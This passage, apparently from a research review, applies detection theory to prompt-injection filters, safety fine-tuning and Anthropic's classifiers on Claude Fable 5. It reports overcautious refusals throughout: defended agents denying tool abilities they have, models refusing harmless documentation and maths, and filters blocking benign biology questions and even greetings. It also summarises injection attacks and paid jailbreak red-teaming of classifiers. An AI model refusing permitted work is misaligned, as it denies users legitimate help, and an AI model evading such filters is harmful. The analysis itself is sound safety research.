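Szczepaniak and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether a text's source sets off a model, in a paper mainly about injections that lie dormant until the user says something like "thanks". They took harmless texts from eight sources, including Wikipedia, two collections of emails and several sets of chatbot instructions. They inserted attacks into the middle of about half the texts and left the rest clean, then trained Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on the mixture for three passes.

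Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the clean Wikipedia pages before this training or after the first pass. It flagged 31% after the second pass and 47% after the third, while its false alarm rate on every other source stayed at or below 3%. PIGuard, another filter, reached a false alarm rate of 39% on Wikipedia when trained on the same data. Szczepaniak and colleagues call this a shortcut based on the source of the text. The shortcut did not show in Prompt Guard 2's combined score, which was best after the third pass.

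This seems to have happened because Prompt Guard 2 could barely tell an attacked Wikipedia page from a clean one, and further training only made it more likely to flag both. On Wikipedia pages, it caught about 29% of attacks after the first pass, 62% after the second and 78% after the third. Together with the false alarm rates, these figures give a d' of about 0.8 after both the second and the third pass, while the criterion fell from +0.1 to −0.35. An association between Wikipedia and attacks in the data would not explain the pattern, because both the attacked and the clean texts came from the same eight sources.

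Detection theory predicts almost exactly this result for a weak detector tuned for data in which half the inputs are attacks. With a d' of 0.8, and if misses and false alarms count equally, the best threshold is 0.4, which catches 66% of attacks and flags 34% of clean pages. The filter came close to both figures after its second pass. The same training mixture did little harm on the other sources, where the filter could recognise attacks. The false alarms on Wikipedia may have required both a high proportion of attacks in training and poor sensitivity.

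A third detector, PIShield, supports this interpretation. It trains only a small classifier on the internal state of a frozen language model. After retraining on the same mixture, it caught every attack in the Wikipedia pages and flagged 0.3% of the clean ones. This also rules out the possibility that the limit of 256 tokens on each text had cut the attacks out of long articles, because PIShield worked under the same limit. Szczepaniak and colleagues attribute the problem to the way full fine-tuning changes a filter, not to the data. Before the retraining, however, PIShield flagged 98% of clean prompts from Alpaca and no clean Wikipedia pages, apparently because it was detecting instructions of any kind.

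Developers can also tell a model directly that a source is untrusted. Meta's version of SecAlign, trained on Llama 3.1, has a special message role for outside data. Li and Zhao tested it on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. When the prompts arrived as ordinary user messages, the model refused 68.0% of the harmful ones and 0.2% of the harmless ones. When they arrived in the role for outside data, the rates rose to 79.6% and 3.6%. The criterion fell from +1.2 to +0.5, as expected if the role signals that attacks are more likely. Estimated sensitivity also fell, from 3.3 to 2.6, but the 3.3 estimate is based on a single false alarm.

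The role did not cause false alarms when the model worked as an agent. Li and Zhao gave the model 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, the simulated workplace, and marked every tool output as outside data. In about a quarter of the tasks, those outputs included attack-like phrases. The model completed 90% of the tasks and never refused or warned of a threat.

### Agents that fail before reading anything

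The original StruQ and SecAlign models did much worse on the same tasks. Li and Zhao examined each agent's first step, when its prompt contained only its instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, so no tool had yet returned text that could contain an injection.

| Model | Valid first action | Refusal | Malformed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, undefended | 96.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3 with StruQ | 22.7% | 8.2% | 69.1% |
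| Llama-3 with SecAlign | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 with Meta's SecAlign | 94.8% | 0.0% | 5.2% |

Mistral showed nearly the same pattern with StruQ and with SecAlign. In one example, a user asks for the quarterly report in the documents folder. The undefended Llama-3 lists the files, while the SecAlign version replies that it cannot interact with file systems, even though its instructions list tools for this.

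These failures are weak evidence that the models expected attacks. The refusal in the example denies an ability and doesn't mention a threat. Most of StruQ's failures were actions that the surrounding software could not read, rather than refusals. That software removed StruQ's delimiters before reading the output, and Li and Zhao confirmed by hand that leftover delimiters weren't the main cause. Lost skill explains malformed actions better than suspicion does. Defence training may have overwritten the models' tool-use skills, much as jailbreak data alone ruined Llama 3.1's exam score.

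The damage also varied widely. Llama-3 with StruQ failed at the first step in 77% of tasks, but the agent software let it try again, and it completed 80% of tasks, compared with 87% for the undefended model. Mistral with SecAlign completed one task out of 97, while the undefended Mistral completed about half. Meta's SecAlign hardly affected performance, so preference training against injections does not always cause this problem.

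### When hits fall as false alarms rise

In another of Li and Zhao's results, hits fell while false alarms rose, which a lower criterion can't explain. Their test set has 289 attacks, many disguised as fiction or written in code, and 61 harmless pieces of technical documentation containing words such as "bypass" and "override".

| Model | Attacks refused | Harmless texts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, undefended | 82.7% | 0% |
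| Llama-3 with StruQ | 37.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 with SecAlign | 26.7% | 24.6% |

With StruQ, the model refused harmless documentation almost twice as often as it refused attacks, which gives a d' of about −0.9. With SecAlign, d' is close to zero. Moving a single threshold along a fixed pair of curves cannot turn the undefended model's results into these.

However, Li and Zhao's choice of test items exaggerates the change. They included 160 of the attacks because an undefended model had refused them and a defended one had complied, and they looked for harmless texts with the opposite pattern. They say the set shows what kinds of failure occur, not how common they are. On the 1,000 prompts described above, which they did not select this way, Meta's SecAlign refused fewer harmful prompts than the undefended Llama 3.1 (68.0% against 79.6%) and also fewer harmless ones (0.2% against 0.6%). Both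 models have a d' of about 3.3, so the defence seems to have raised the criterion slightly and left sensitivity unchanged. That comparison includes only four false alarms, but it gives no sign that defence training generally lowers hits while raising false alarms.

Even if the pattern in the selected set were typical, it would refute only the version of absorbed prevalence in which a model uses one threshold for all text. A model may instead have a low threshold for text with attack words and a high one for text without them. Li and Zhao's harmless texts contain such words, and many of their attacks avoid them. A model with a d' of 3 in each group would match StruQ's results if its threshold were −0.54 for text with attack words and 3.32 for text without them. If missed attacks and false alarms are equally bad, these thresholds are best when attacks outnumber harmless texts by about 450 to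 1 among texts with the words, and harmless texts outnumber attacks by about 240 to 1 among the rest. Ratios that extreme are possible in synthetic data, where the same few phrases recur across many attacks.

The pooled results can look like a collapse in sensitivity even when the model still separates attacks from harmless text within each group. The model could also have lost that ability, or the defence training could have overwritten some of its earlier training to refuse harmful requests, which would lower the hit rate even if attack words had no effect. To choose between these explanations, researchers need to compare attacks and harmless texts that share the same cue. If the model flags nearly all of both, the cue alone determines the result. If it flags the attacks much more often, it still uses other evidence but has a strong bias towards flagging text as an attack.

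Most of the diagnostic tests use only harmless inputs, so they can't compare a model's responses to attacked and clean text. The Wikipedia experiment can, because it includes attacked and clean pages from the same source, and the problem there was mainly poor sensitivity. Li and Zhao's breakdown of the harmless texts partly shows whether attack words alone cause refusals. Llama-3 with StruQ refused about 70% of the texts with attack words, whether or not they were about security. With SecAlign, it refused 14 of the 31 about security and 1 of the 30 about other subjects. The SecAlign model's refusals therefore depended on the subject as well as the attack words.

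### Harmless examples made from harmful ones

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried the appropriate remedy for shortcut cues, adding harmless training examples that contain the same cues. They had GPT-4o remove whatever made each training request harmful and keep the rest. For example, it changed a request for how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents into one for how to open the cabinet and retrieve them legally.

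Fine-tuning on harmful requests alone made a version of Llama-3 refuse all of these cleaned-up requests, up from 4%. When harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71%. Rewording the requests to resemble the originals less and less lowered that rate to 45%, so refusals depended partly on how closely a harmless request resembled a harmful one from training.

The researchers then trained models on the same harmful data with one of two harmless sets, either about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca or 248 examples made from the cleaned-up requests. Averaging over their three harmful and five harmless test sets gives these results:

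| Model and harmless training data | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 22,000 general examples | 99.5% | 89.6% | 1.4 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3, 248 matched examples | 95.6% | 28.5% | 2.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 22,000 general examples | 99.7% | 67.5% | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 248 matched examples | 96.8% | 28.5% | 2.4 | −0.6 |

The harmful data stayed the same, so the choice of harmless data must have caused the difference. The matched examples made both models much less likely to refuse, but also let a few more attacks succeed. They clearly improved sensitivity only in Llama-3. Xue and colleagues' figures don't show refusals falling below their level before safety training on any of the harmless test sets, although the paper says they did. Refusals before that training averaged 7% for Llama-3 and 4% for Qwen2.5, both uncensored versions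 that also complied with most harmful requests.

The overall share of attacks can't explain the improvement. Assuming one cleaned-up request for each harmful one, attacks would make up about half of the matched training data but only about 1% of the data with Alpaca, although the training method also weighted the two kinds of example separately. False alarms were fewer with the larger share of attacks. That result is compatible with models absorbing how common attacks are in a particular context, but not with models absorbing how common they are in the training data overall.

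Refusals of school maths problems are harder to explain. Llama-3 refused 96% of these problems after training with the Alpaca examples, but 1% after training with the matched examples. Maths problems share few words or events with requests to commit crimes, so a specific cue is unlikely to have set off the refusals. A model trained on harmful requests and Alpaca examples can separate the two by style or subject without learning what harm is, and it may then refuse anything unlike Alpaca. It can't separate matched examples this way, because each differs from its harmful partner mainly in being harmless. But Zong and colleagues found that 5,000 Alpaca examples sharply reduced false refusals, so some detail of the training may explain why the 22,000 examples did so badly here.

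The harmless lookalikes that Shire and Kim added to their training data had a narrower benefit. They added only 419 to about 27,000 other examples, so the overall share of attacks hardly changed. The lookalikes cut the strongest detector's false alarm rate from 48% to 0.1% on similar lookalikes, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. Varying the number added from 100 to 419 made no clear difference on the public prompts. The detector seems to have learned that one particular style of writing about security is safe, since both rates should have fallen if it had learned to expect fewer attacks whenever people discuss security.

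## Measurements that separate sensitivity from willingness to refuse

To tell whether a change affected a model's sensitivity or its willingness to refuse, researchers need to measure how often it refuses both harmful and harmless requests, using the same requests before and after the change. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) did this with 13 models in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, changing only the system prompt.

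### The same requests under 72 system prompts

The 72 prompts came from eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering, refusing, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. One "refuse" prompt was "Be safety-first when responding", and one "answer" prompt was "Respond helpfully and directly when you can." Each family had three levels of detail, with three wordings at each level. Vague prompts only named the priority, explicit prompts stated when to apply it, and the most detailed prompts added what to do in doubtful cases.

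Ten open-weight models answered 600 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones. The safe requests all came from XSTest, and the unsafe ones came from XSTest and HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A small language model classified each reply without seeing the request or the system prompt. Refusals counted as hits on unsafe requests and as false alarms on safe ones.

The average criterion was 0.302 under "refuse" prompts and 0.553 under "answer" prompts, and all 13 models had a lower criterion under the "refuse" prompts. At these average criteria, a model with a d' of 2.4, about the average, would refuse 82% of unsafe requests and 6.7% of safe ones under the "refuse" prompts, compared with 74% and 4.0% under the "answer" prompts.

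Prompts affected sensitivity much less than they affected the criterion. Gupta and Tanwisuth measured each effect with partial η², the share of variation that a factor explains after the effects of the other factors are removed. The prompt family had a partial η² of 0.286 for the criterion and 0.080 for d'. Average d' was 2.46 under "answer" prompts and 2.25 under "evidence" prompts. This gap of 0.21 in d' corresponds to smaller shifts in the z-scores of the refusal rates than the gap of 0.25 in the criterion, c. A change of 0.25 in c shifts both z-scores by 0.25, while a change of 0.21 in d', split evenly, shifts each by only about 0.1, in opposite directions.

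Even the small effect on d' may come partly from how refusals were counted. The scoring treated a clarifying question or a safe alternative in reply to a harmful request as a miss. "Clarify" prompts raised the share of clarifying replies from 32% to 47%, which could lower the measured d' without making a model worse at recognising harm. The labels were also imperfect. A human rater classified 27 replies from the three frontier models as safe alternatives, but the automated judge agreed on only five.

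More detailed prompts also lowered the criterion, while sensitivity hardly changed:

| Level of detail | c | d' |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.506 | 2.36 |
| Explicit | 0.435 | 2.35 |
| Explicit, with instructions for doubtful cases | 0.363 | 2.41 |

The extra detail may have lowered the criterion because the longer prompts mention harm and refusal more, not because they are clearer. Even the most detailed "answer" prompts instruct the model to refuse or change course if answering would be unsafe. Mentioning danger might alone make a model more willing to refuse, as the explanation based on warnings would predict.

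To save money, the three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each. Of the 28 requests given to all 13 models, only eight were unsafe. If a model refuses seven of the eight instead of six, its criterion falls by about 0.24, nearly the whole difference between the "refuse" and "answer" prompts. The sensitivity estimates for these models, from 2.9 for Claude to 4.1 for Gemini, are therefore rough. The main result doesn't depend on them, because the ten open-weight models alone show the same pattern, with a partial η² of 0.360 for the criterion and 0.063 for d'.

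In detection theory, the best criterion is ln(β)/d', so a fall of 0.25 at a d' of 2.4 is optimal if the odds of an attack rise by a factor of 1.8. Going from one attack in 1,000 inputs to one in two raises the odds by a factor of 999. The prompts therefore shifted the criterion far less than training on balanced data would if a model fully learned the prevalence of attacks in that data.

The differences between models were much larger than the differences between prompts, and the choice of model had a partial η² of 0.942 for the criterion. If absorbed prevalence matters, it contributes to the differences between models, but so do the penalties used in training, the choice of examples and the original model. Changing the system prompt can't separate these causes, because each model's training stays the same. Also, none of the 72 prompts stated how common harmful requests were.

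### Whether safer models refuse more harmless requests

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, tested 32 models from eight families and found the rank correlation of 0.89 mentioned earlier between safety and over-refusal. Models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight models and found a correlation of −0.032 between over-refusal and harmful compliance, the share of toxic prompts that a model answers with harmful content. Since harmful compliance is the opposite of safety, a trade-off should have produced a clearly negative correlation. They conclude that the two kinds of failure are almost unrelated.

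Cui and colleagues also found that a system prompt asking for helpful and safe replies increased refusals of both toxic and harmless prompts in all four models they tried it on. Without the system prompt, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 62% of toxic prompts and 12.7% of harmless ones. Adding it raised those rates by about 35 and 55 percentage points, respectively. By these figures, sensitivity (d') stayed at about 1.4 while the criterion for refusing fell from +0.4 to −1.2. A shift of that size would be the right response if the odds of harm rose tenfold, so some system prompts have much larger effects than those in the 13-model study. In Mistral Large, the refusal rate rose by about 20 points on toxic prompts and only about 10 on harmless ones.

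So when their instructions change, at least some models make fewer errors of one kind and more of the other. A comparison of different models may or may not show the same trade-off, depending on the test prompts, the measures and the models.

#### Different prompts and measures

Both studies used prompts from OR-Bench. To make them, Cui and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful prompts as borderline ones that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether each result was safe. Prompts that most of the models judged safe went into a harmless set of 80,000, and the rest went into a toxic set.

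The correlation of 0.89 comes from a harder subset of about 1,000 harmless prompts, each refused by at least three large models. Refusal rates on this subset ranged from 3% for Llama 3.1 70B to 99.8% for Claude 2.1. The narrow error margins in the audit imply that it used the full set of 80,000 prompts instead. Nine of the 22 models in its results table refused fewer than 1% of those prompts, which leaves little variation for calculating a correlation.

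The hard subset could also exaggerate the correlation. In a worked example, Cui and colleagues estimate that 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are actually toxic. This would be about 1,400 of the 80,000, more than the whole hard subset contains. Models presumably refuse toxic prompts more often, so selecting prompts that several models refused would also pick up these mislabeled ones. Some apparent false alarms would then be hits, which by itself would make the two refusal rates rise together.

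The studies also measured safety differently. Cui and colleagues counted how often a model refused toxic prompts. The audit counted a model as safe even if it answered a toxic prompt by correcting the prompt's false premise instead of refusing. A model can therefore score well on harmful compliance while having few hits as defined here.

Harmful compliance is also hard to judge. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, whose over-refusal figures correlated at 0.990 but whose harmful-compliance figures correlated at only 0.356. If both judges are equally noisy, even a perfect relationship between the two failures would shrink to a correlation of about 0.6. (The main results use the judge that agreed more often with a human reader, so the loss may be smaller.)

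#### Different models

The correlation is near zero partly because of Airavata, an unusual Indian model that refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts but also gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones. Without it, the correlation in the audit's OR-Bench results is about −0.38. A rank correlation, which is less affected by extreme values, is about −0.31 even with Airavata included. Both figures are consistent with a weak trade-off.

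The choice of models probably explains more of the difference between the two papers' results than the two years between their publication, since most of the audited models date from 2023 to early 2025. Cui and colleagues tested many large commercial models, while the audit covered only open-weight ones, including several small models built for particular regions or languages. These small models may vary more in how well they recognise harm.

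Large differences in sensitivity between models can hide a trade-off that exists within every model. Suppose two models have a d' of 1.5 and two have a d' of 3.5, and one model in each pair has a low criterion and the other a high one.

| Model | d' | c | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | −0.5 | 89% | 40% |
| B | 1.5 | +0.5 | 60% | 11% |
| C | 3.5 | −0.5 | 99% | 11% |
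| D | 3.5 | +0.5 | 89% | 1% |

Raising the criterion lowers the refusal rates for both attacks and harmless requests, as the steps from A to B and from C to D show. But the rank correlation between the two rates across all four models is zero. Better sensitivity raises the refusal rate for attacks and lowers it for harmless requests, which cancels the criterion's effect on the correlation.

The general rule follows from the definitions of d' and c:

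z(H) = d'/2 − c

z(F) = −d'/2 − c

Across any group of models, the covariance of z(H) and z(F), which measures how far they rise and fall together, is therefore

variance of c − (variance of d')/4

The covariance is zero when d' has twice the standard deviation of c, as in the table. If d' and c vary independently, the correlation is 0.89 when d' has about half the standard deviation of c. So both studies could be right about their own models, even if lowering the criterion would make every model refuse more requests of every kind.

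Individual models in the audit differ in both sensitivity and willingness to refuse. To estimate d' and the criterion c, we can count every harmless reply to a toxic prompt as a hit, although many of these replies were not refusals. Llama 3 8B then has a d' of 4.0 and a c of −0.8, while DeepSeek-R1 7B has a d' of 3.3 and a c of +1.1, so the two differ mainly in caution. Airavata has a d' of only 1.4, which explains how it can both refuse harmless prompts and reply harmfully to toxic ones. Qwen2.5 7B has a d' of 5.4 and rarely does either.

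A model that refuses more harmless requests than another may have learned to expect more attacks, or it may be worse at distinguishing attacks from harmless requests. A developer can't tell which from the refusal rate on harmless requests alone.

### Models that predict their own refusals

Researchers can also ask a model whether it would refuse a request. For *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) assembled 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, ranging from plainly safe to plainly harmful, with two paraphrases of each. The plainly harmful ones came from AdvBench. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse, then received the same request in a fresh conversation. The "signal" in this study is the model's own refusal, so a hit is a refusal that the model predicted.

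| Model | d' | c | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% |

Llama was as good as Sonnet 4.5 at distinguishing the requests it would refuse from those it would answer, but it predicted refusal far too readily. It wrongly predicted refusal for 31% of the requests that it consistently answered. Sonnet 4 also erred toward predicting refusal. It wrongly predicted refusal 60 times and missed only three actual refusals.

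A negative criterion here means that the model predicts more refusals than it makes, not that it refuses too much. A model can thus have one threshold for judging a request and another for refusing it. This matters for tests that ask a model whether a prompt is an attack, such as the test on NotInject prompts in the study of surface heuristics. A model might call a harmless prompt an attack in such a test and still answer it in normal use.

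d' was 40% to 75% lower for requests that a model refused in only some of their versions. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because even a model that is good at predicting its own refusals will be less accurate when rewording a request can change whether it refuses. Gondil found the most errors on requests labelled "likely harmful", which models refused 57% of the time. Responses to requests labelled "borderline" were easy to predict because models almost never refused them.

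### Prevalence in the prompt

Two studies came closer to testing the effect of expectations by varying how common the target was within the prompt. In the first, *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three small open-weight models numbered lists of sentences, mostly tweets and Wikipedia comments, and asked which were harmful. Harmful sentences made up 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of each list, and the models could infer this share from the list itself. Each setting had 128 randomly drawn lists.

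As harmful sentences became more common, the models flagged more of the list, and the share they flagged stayed fairly close to the share that was harmful. A detector with a fixed threshold would also flag more when there is more to find, but its hit rate should stay the same. In these experiments the hit rate rose. The models seem to have lowered their criterion, flagging a sentence more readily when the sentences around it were harmful, although they may also have become better at recognising harm. The graphs don't include false alarm rates, so we can't calculate how much each change contributed.

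The models missed a larger share of the harmful sentences when harm was rare, as human screeners do with weapons and tumours. They did not widen what they counted as harmful, the way people did when they judged blue dots without feedback.

The same models flagged far too much when they judged one sentence at a time. In a collection where 11% of the comments were toxic, Llama 3 flagged 37%. On a version with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, it caught 98% of the toxic ones and flagged 30% of the others, which gives a d' of 2.6 and a criterion of −0.8. Qwen2.5 caught 93% and flagged 13%, which gives the same d' and a criterion of −0.2. A filter that checks each message alone also has no surrounding messages to show how rare attacks are.

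Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that the models have a built-in expectation about how common harmful text is, because the models' overall score was highest when about a quarter of the sentences were harmful. This is weak evidence, since the score averages performance on harmful and harmless sentences in a way that depends on the mixture, so it could peak at some proportion of harmful sentences even if a model had no such expectation.

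#### Stated base rates

The second study, *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), told models the prevalence directly. Models read German texts and judged whether a human or an AI had written each one, a task unrelated to attacks. The prompt gave the share of AI-written texts as either 20% or 80%, and Laubrock measured how far this moved the log-odds of answering "AI".

At a base rate of 20%, the odds that a text is by an AI are 1 to 4, and at 80% they are 4 to 1, which is 16 times higher. As the rate rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal observer would add ln(16), or 2.77, to the log-odds for every text and weigh the evidence in the text the same way. Laubrock tested six base models, trained only to continue text, and the versions of them trained further to act as assistants.

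| | Shift in log-odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 2.77 | 16 |
| Six base models | 0.18 to 1.40 | 1.2 to 4 |
| Five of the six assistants | 3.67 to 10.93 | 39 to 56,000 |
| The sixth assistant, OLMo 3 Think | 1.21 | 3.4 |

The base models underused the stated rate, as people usually do, while most assistants overreacted to it. Some of this overreaction came from the prompt's wording: when the prompt gave the human share first, the shift for Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61. The assistants also gave more extreme log-odds in general. The stated rate moved most assistants only somewhat more than it moved the base models, relative to how much each model's judgments differed between texts.

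As detection theory predicts, the stated rate mainly affected the criterion. Raising the rate from 20% to 80% moved the criterion by 1.19 on average, always towards "AI" when it moved. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

Laubrock suggests that assistants may treat a sentence about prevalence as a hint about which answer the user expects. If so, a developer who warns a model about attacks might make it more suspicious than the warning justifies. But a model can react strongly to a rate stated in its prompt without having learned the rate in its training data.

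Laubrock also ran a training experiment, but it varied the labels on the training texts rather than the share of AI texts. In one condition the labels were random, so the texts offered no useful evidence about them. The criterion ranged from −1.10 to +2.33 across three training runs in this condition. If about half the random labels were "AI", a model that learned this share perfectly would give every text a 50% probability of being labeled "AI", and small random differences in training would decide whether it answered "AI" almost always or almost never. So even if a model learns the prevalence in its training data, a balanced mixture doesn't determine how often it raises false alarms on inputs it can't tell apart.

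## False alarm rates that developers report from real traffic

Most false alarm rates in published research come from prompts that researchers wrote or selected, often because they expected the prompts to cause mistakes. Developers can also count how many requests their safeguards block in ordinary traffic. But nobody has labelled that traffic, so developers don't know how many of the blocked requests were attacks.

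### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published traffic figures for several generations of filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one filter to read the user's input and another to read the model's output as it appears. A language model generated most of the training examples from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry.

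An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. Nearly all of these refusals must have been false alarms, since far fewer than 44% of Claude's users are trying to build a weapon. The researchers had prioritized resistance to jailbreaks in both the design and the thresholds. They then expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and varied the training examples more, and the refusal rate fell to about 1.74%. Because they made these changes together, we can't tell how much each one contributed.

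Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the share of jailbreak attempts that failed from 14% to 95%. It added about 19 refusals across 5,000 random conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. The filters blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, the exam used in several earlier experiments, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. A working chemist could therefore get far more false alarms than the average user.

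In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared an older pair of filters with three newer systems that judge each reply together with the request. They paid people to attack all four systems.

| System | Production requests refused | Serious jailbreaks found per million attack queries |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Single filter reading request and reply | 0.038% | 8.9 |
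| Two filters in sequence | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Anthropic ran the final system in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which records a filter's decisions without acting on them. A small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity flagged about 5.5% of traffic for a second filter. Together they would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, which is less than 1% of what the classifier flagged.

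Cunningham and colleagues present 0.05% as a large improvement on the earlier 0.38%, but the older figure was for a filter with a different constitution and counted added refusals per conversation. Their own version of the previous generation refused only 0.073%, so the real improvement is probably smaller. The newer systems seem to miss fewer attacks while refusing fewer requests, which a change of threshold alone can't achieve. The evidence on misses is limited for the final system, because attackers found only one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts and would have found only about four at the previous generation's rate.

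For most of these systems, the researchers chose a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. This corrects for whatever attack rate the filter learned in training, because if all the scores are higher, the developer sets a higher threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also filters in two stages, but its first stage checks only whether the content is about biology. How often that stage triggers would depend mainly on how often people discuss biology.

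### The filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with much broader filters. The filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier language models, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor). In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggered a filter went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user saw a notice. Developers using the API got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback.

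According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement, the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This is a trigger rate, which combines hits and false alarms. If p is the share of sessions that contain an attack, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, the trigger rate is

T = pH + (1 − p)F

Rearranging gives the false alarm rate:

F = (T − pH) / (1 − p)

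If the filters triggered in exactly 5% of sessions and caught 90% of attacks, the false alarm rate would depend on how many sessions contained an attack, which Anthropic did not report.

| Sessions containing an attack | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.1% | 18% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.5% | 90% |

Filters with the same trigger rate can be wrong in almost all of their flags or almost none. But when attacks are rare, the false alarm rate (the share of harmless traffic that gets flagged) can't be much higher than the trigger rate, which is only 0.05% in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

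The two trigger rates are also measured differently, one per session and the other per request. A session may contain many requests, each of which can trigger a filter. If every session had 20 requests with equal and independent chances of triggering, a rate of 5% per session would mean that about one request in 390, or 0.26%, triggered a filter.

Even a very low false alarm rate affects many people when a model has enough users. If a billion people each sent one harmless request a day, a rate of 0.05% would cause 500,000 false alarms a day. These would be concentrated among users whose work resembles what the filter is built to detect. If those users made up 1% of the total and received all the false alarms, 5% of their requests would be blocked.

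#### Giraffes and greetings

An unsigned report, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, describes a test of Fable 5's safety filters on 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 15 from each of eight subjects. The filters blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 11 on virology, 9 on college chemistry and 8 on college medicine. They blocked none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

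The overall rate of 36% is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the tester chose half of the subjects for being close to biology, chemistry or medicine. The tester is also unknown and measured the filters at a single point in time. But the biology result is credible, because Anthropic later acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had intentionally launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked".

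Other testers saw a similar pattern. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another evaluation company, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. The unsigned test found no blocks on computer security questions, perhaps because they covered textbook concepts. In *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, Fable 5's refusals were overwhelmingly on questions about biologics.

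There were also complaints about messages with nothing scientific in them. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* cites a report by Mike Famulare, a disease-modelling scientist, that Fable 5 switched models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It adds that users say this can happen on their first turn. The headline misuses the 5% figure, which covers all triggers, not just greetings. The conversation may also not have been empty when the user sent the greeting. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the filters check everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so a disease modeller's files could trigger a block whatever the message was. If the conversation was empty, blocking a greeting would be a serious fault in the filter.

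#### Deliberate caution

A filter biased toward finding attacks in every subject should have blocked some mathematics and philosophy too. It blocked none out of 45, though the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Anthropic says it decided to block the one subject where the blocks cluster because a miss there could be catastrophic. The filter could also have learned a high attack rate for that subject, but Anthropic's explanation is simpler.

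Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company knows are probably harmless but blocks anyway. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. This fits the explanation that false alarms come from giving high priority to avoiding misses. The blocked giraffe question was harmless, so it counts as a false alarm, but it may not have been a detection error, because the filter was meant to stop nearly all biology.

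The later changes show how Anthropic moved the boundary:

- **July:** Fable 5 returned after a suspension of almost three weeks under US export controls. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities, so Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic lists debugging and secure coding among the uses for which any block is likely to be a false alarm.
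- **August:** Anthropic rewrote the biology filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, made new training data from it and retrained the filter. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. If the filter had blocked nearly every biology query before, it would still block roughly 15%, including the research on viruses and toxins that Anthropic means to block.
- **September:** Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could also see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

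Of these changes, the July one most resembles the effect that attack-heavy training is supposed to have, because training against one attack made the filter more likely to flag related work. The August change had the opposite effect by using better harmless examples, much as matched examples did in the experiments by Xue and colleagues. Neither announcement gives the proportion of attacks in the training data, so we can't tell from them whether that proportion mattered.

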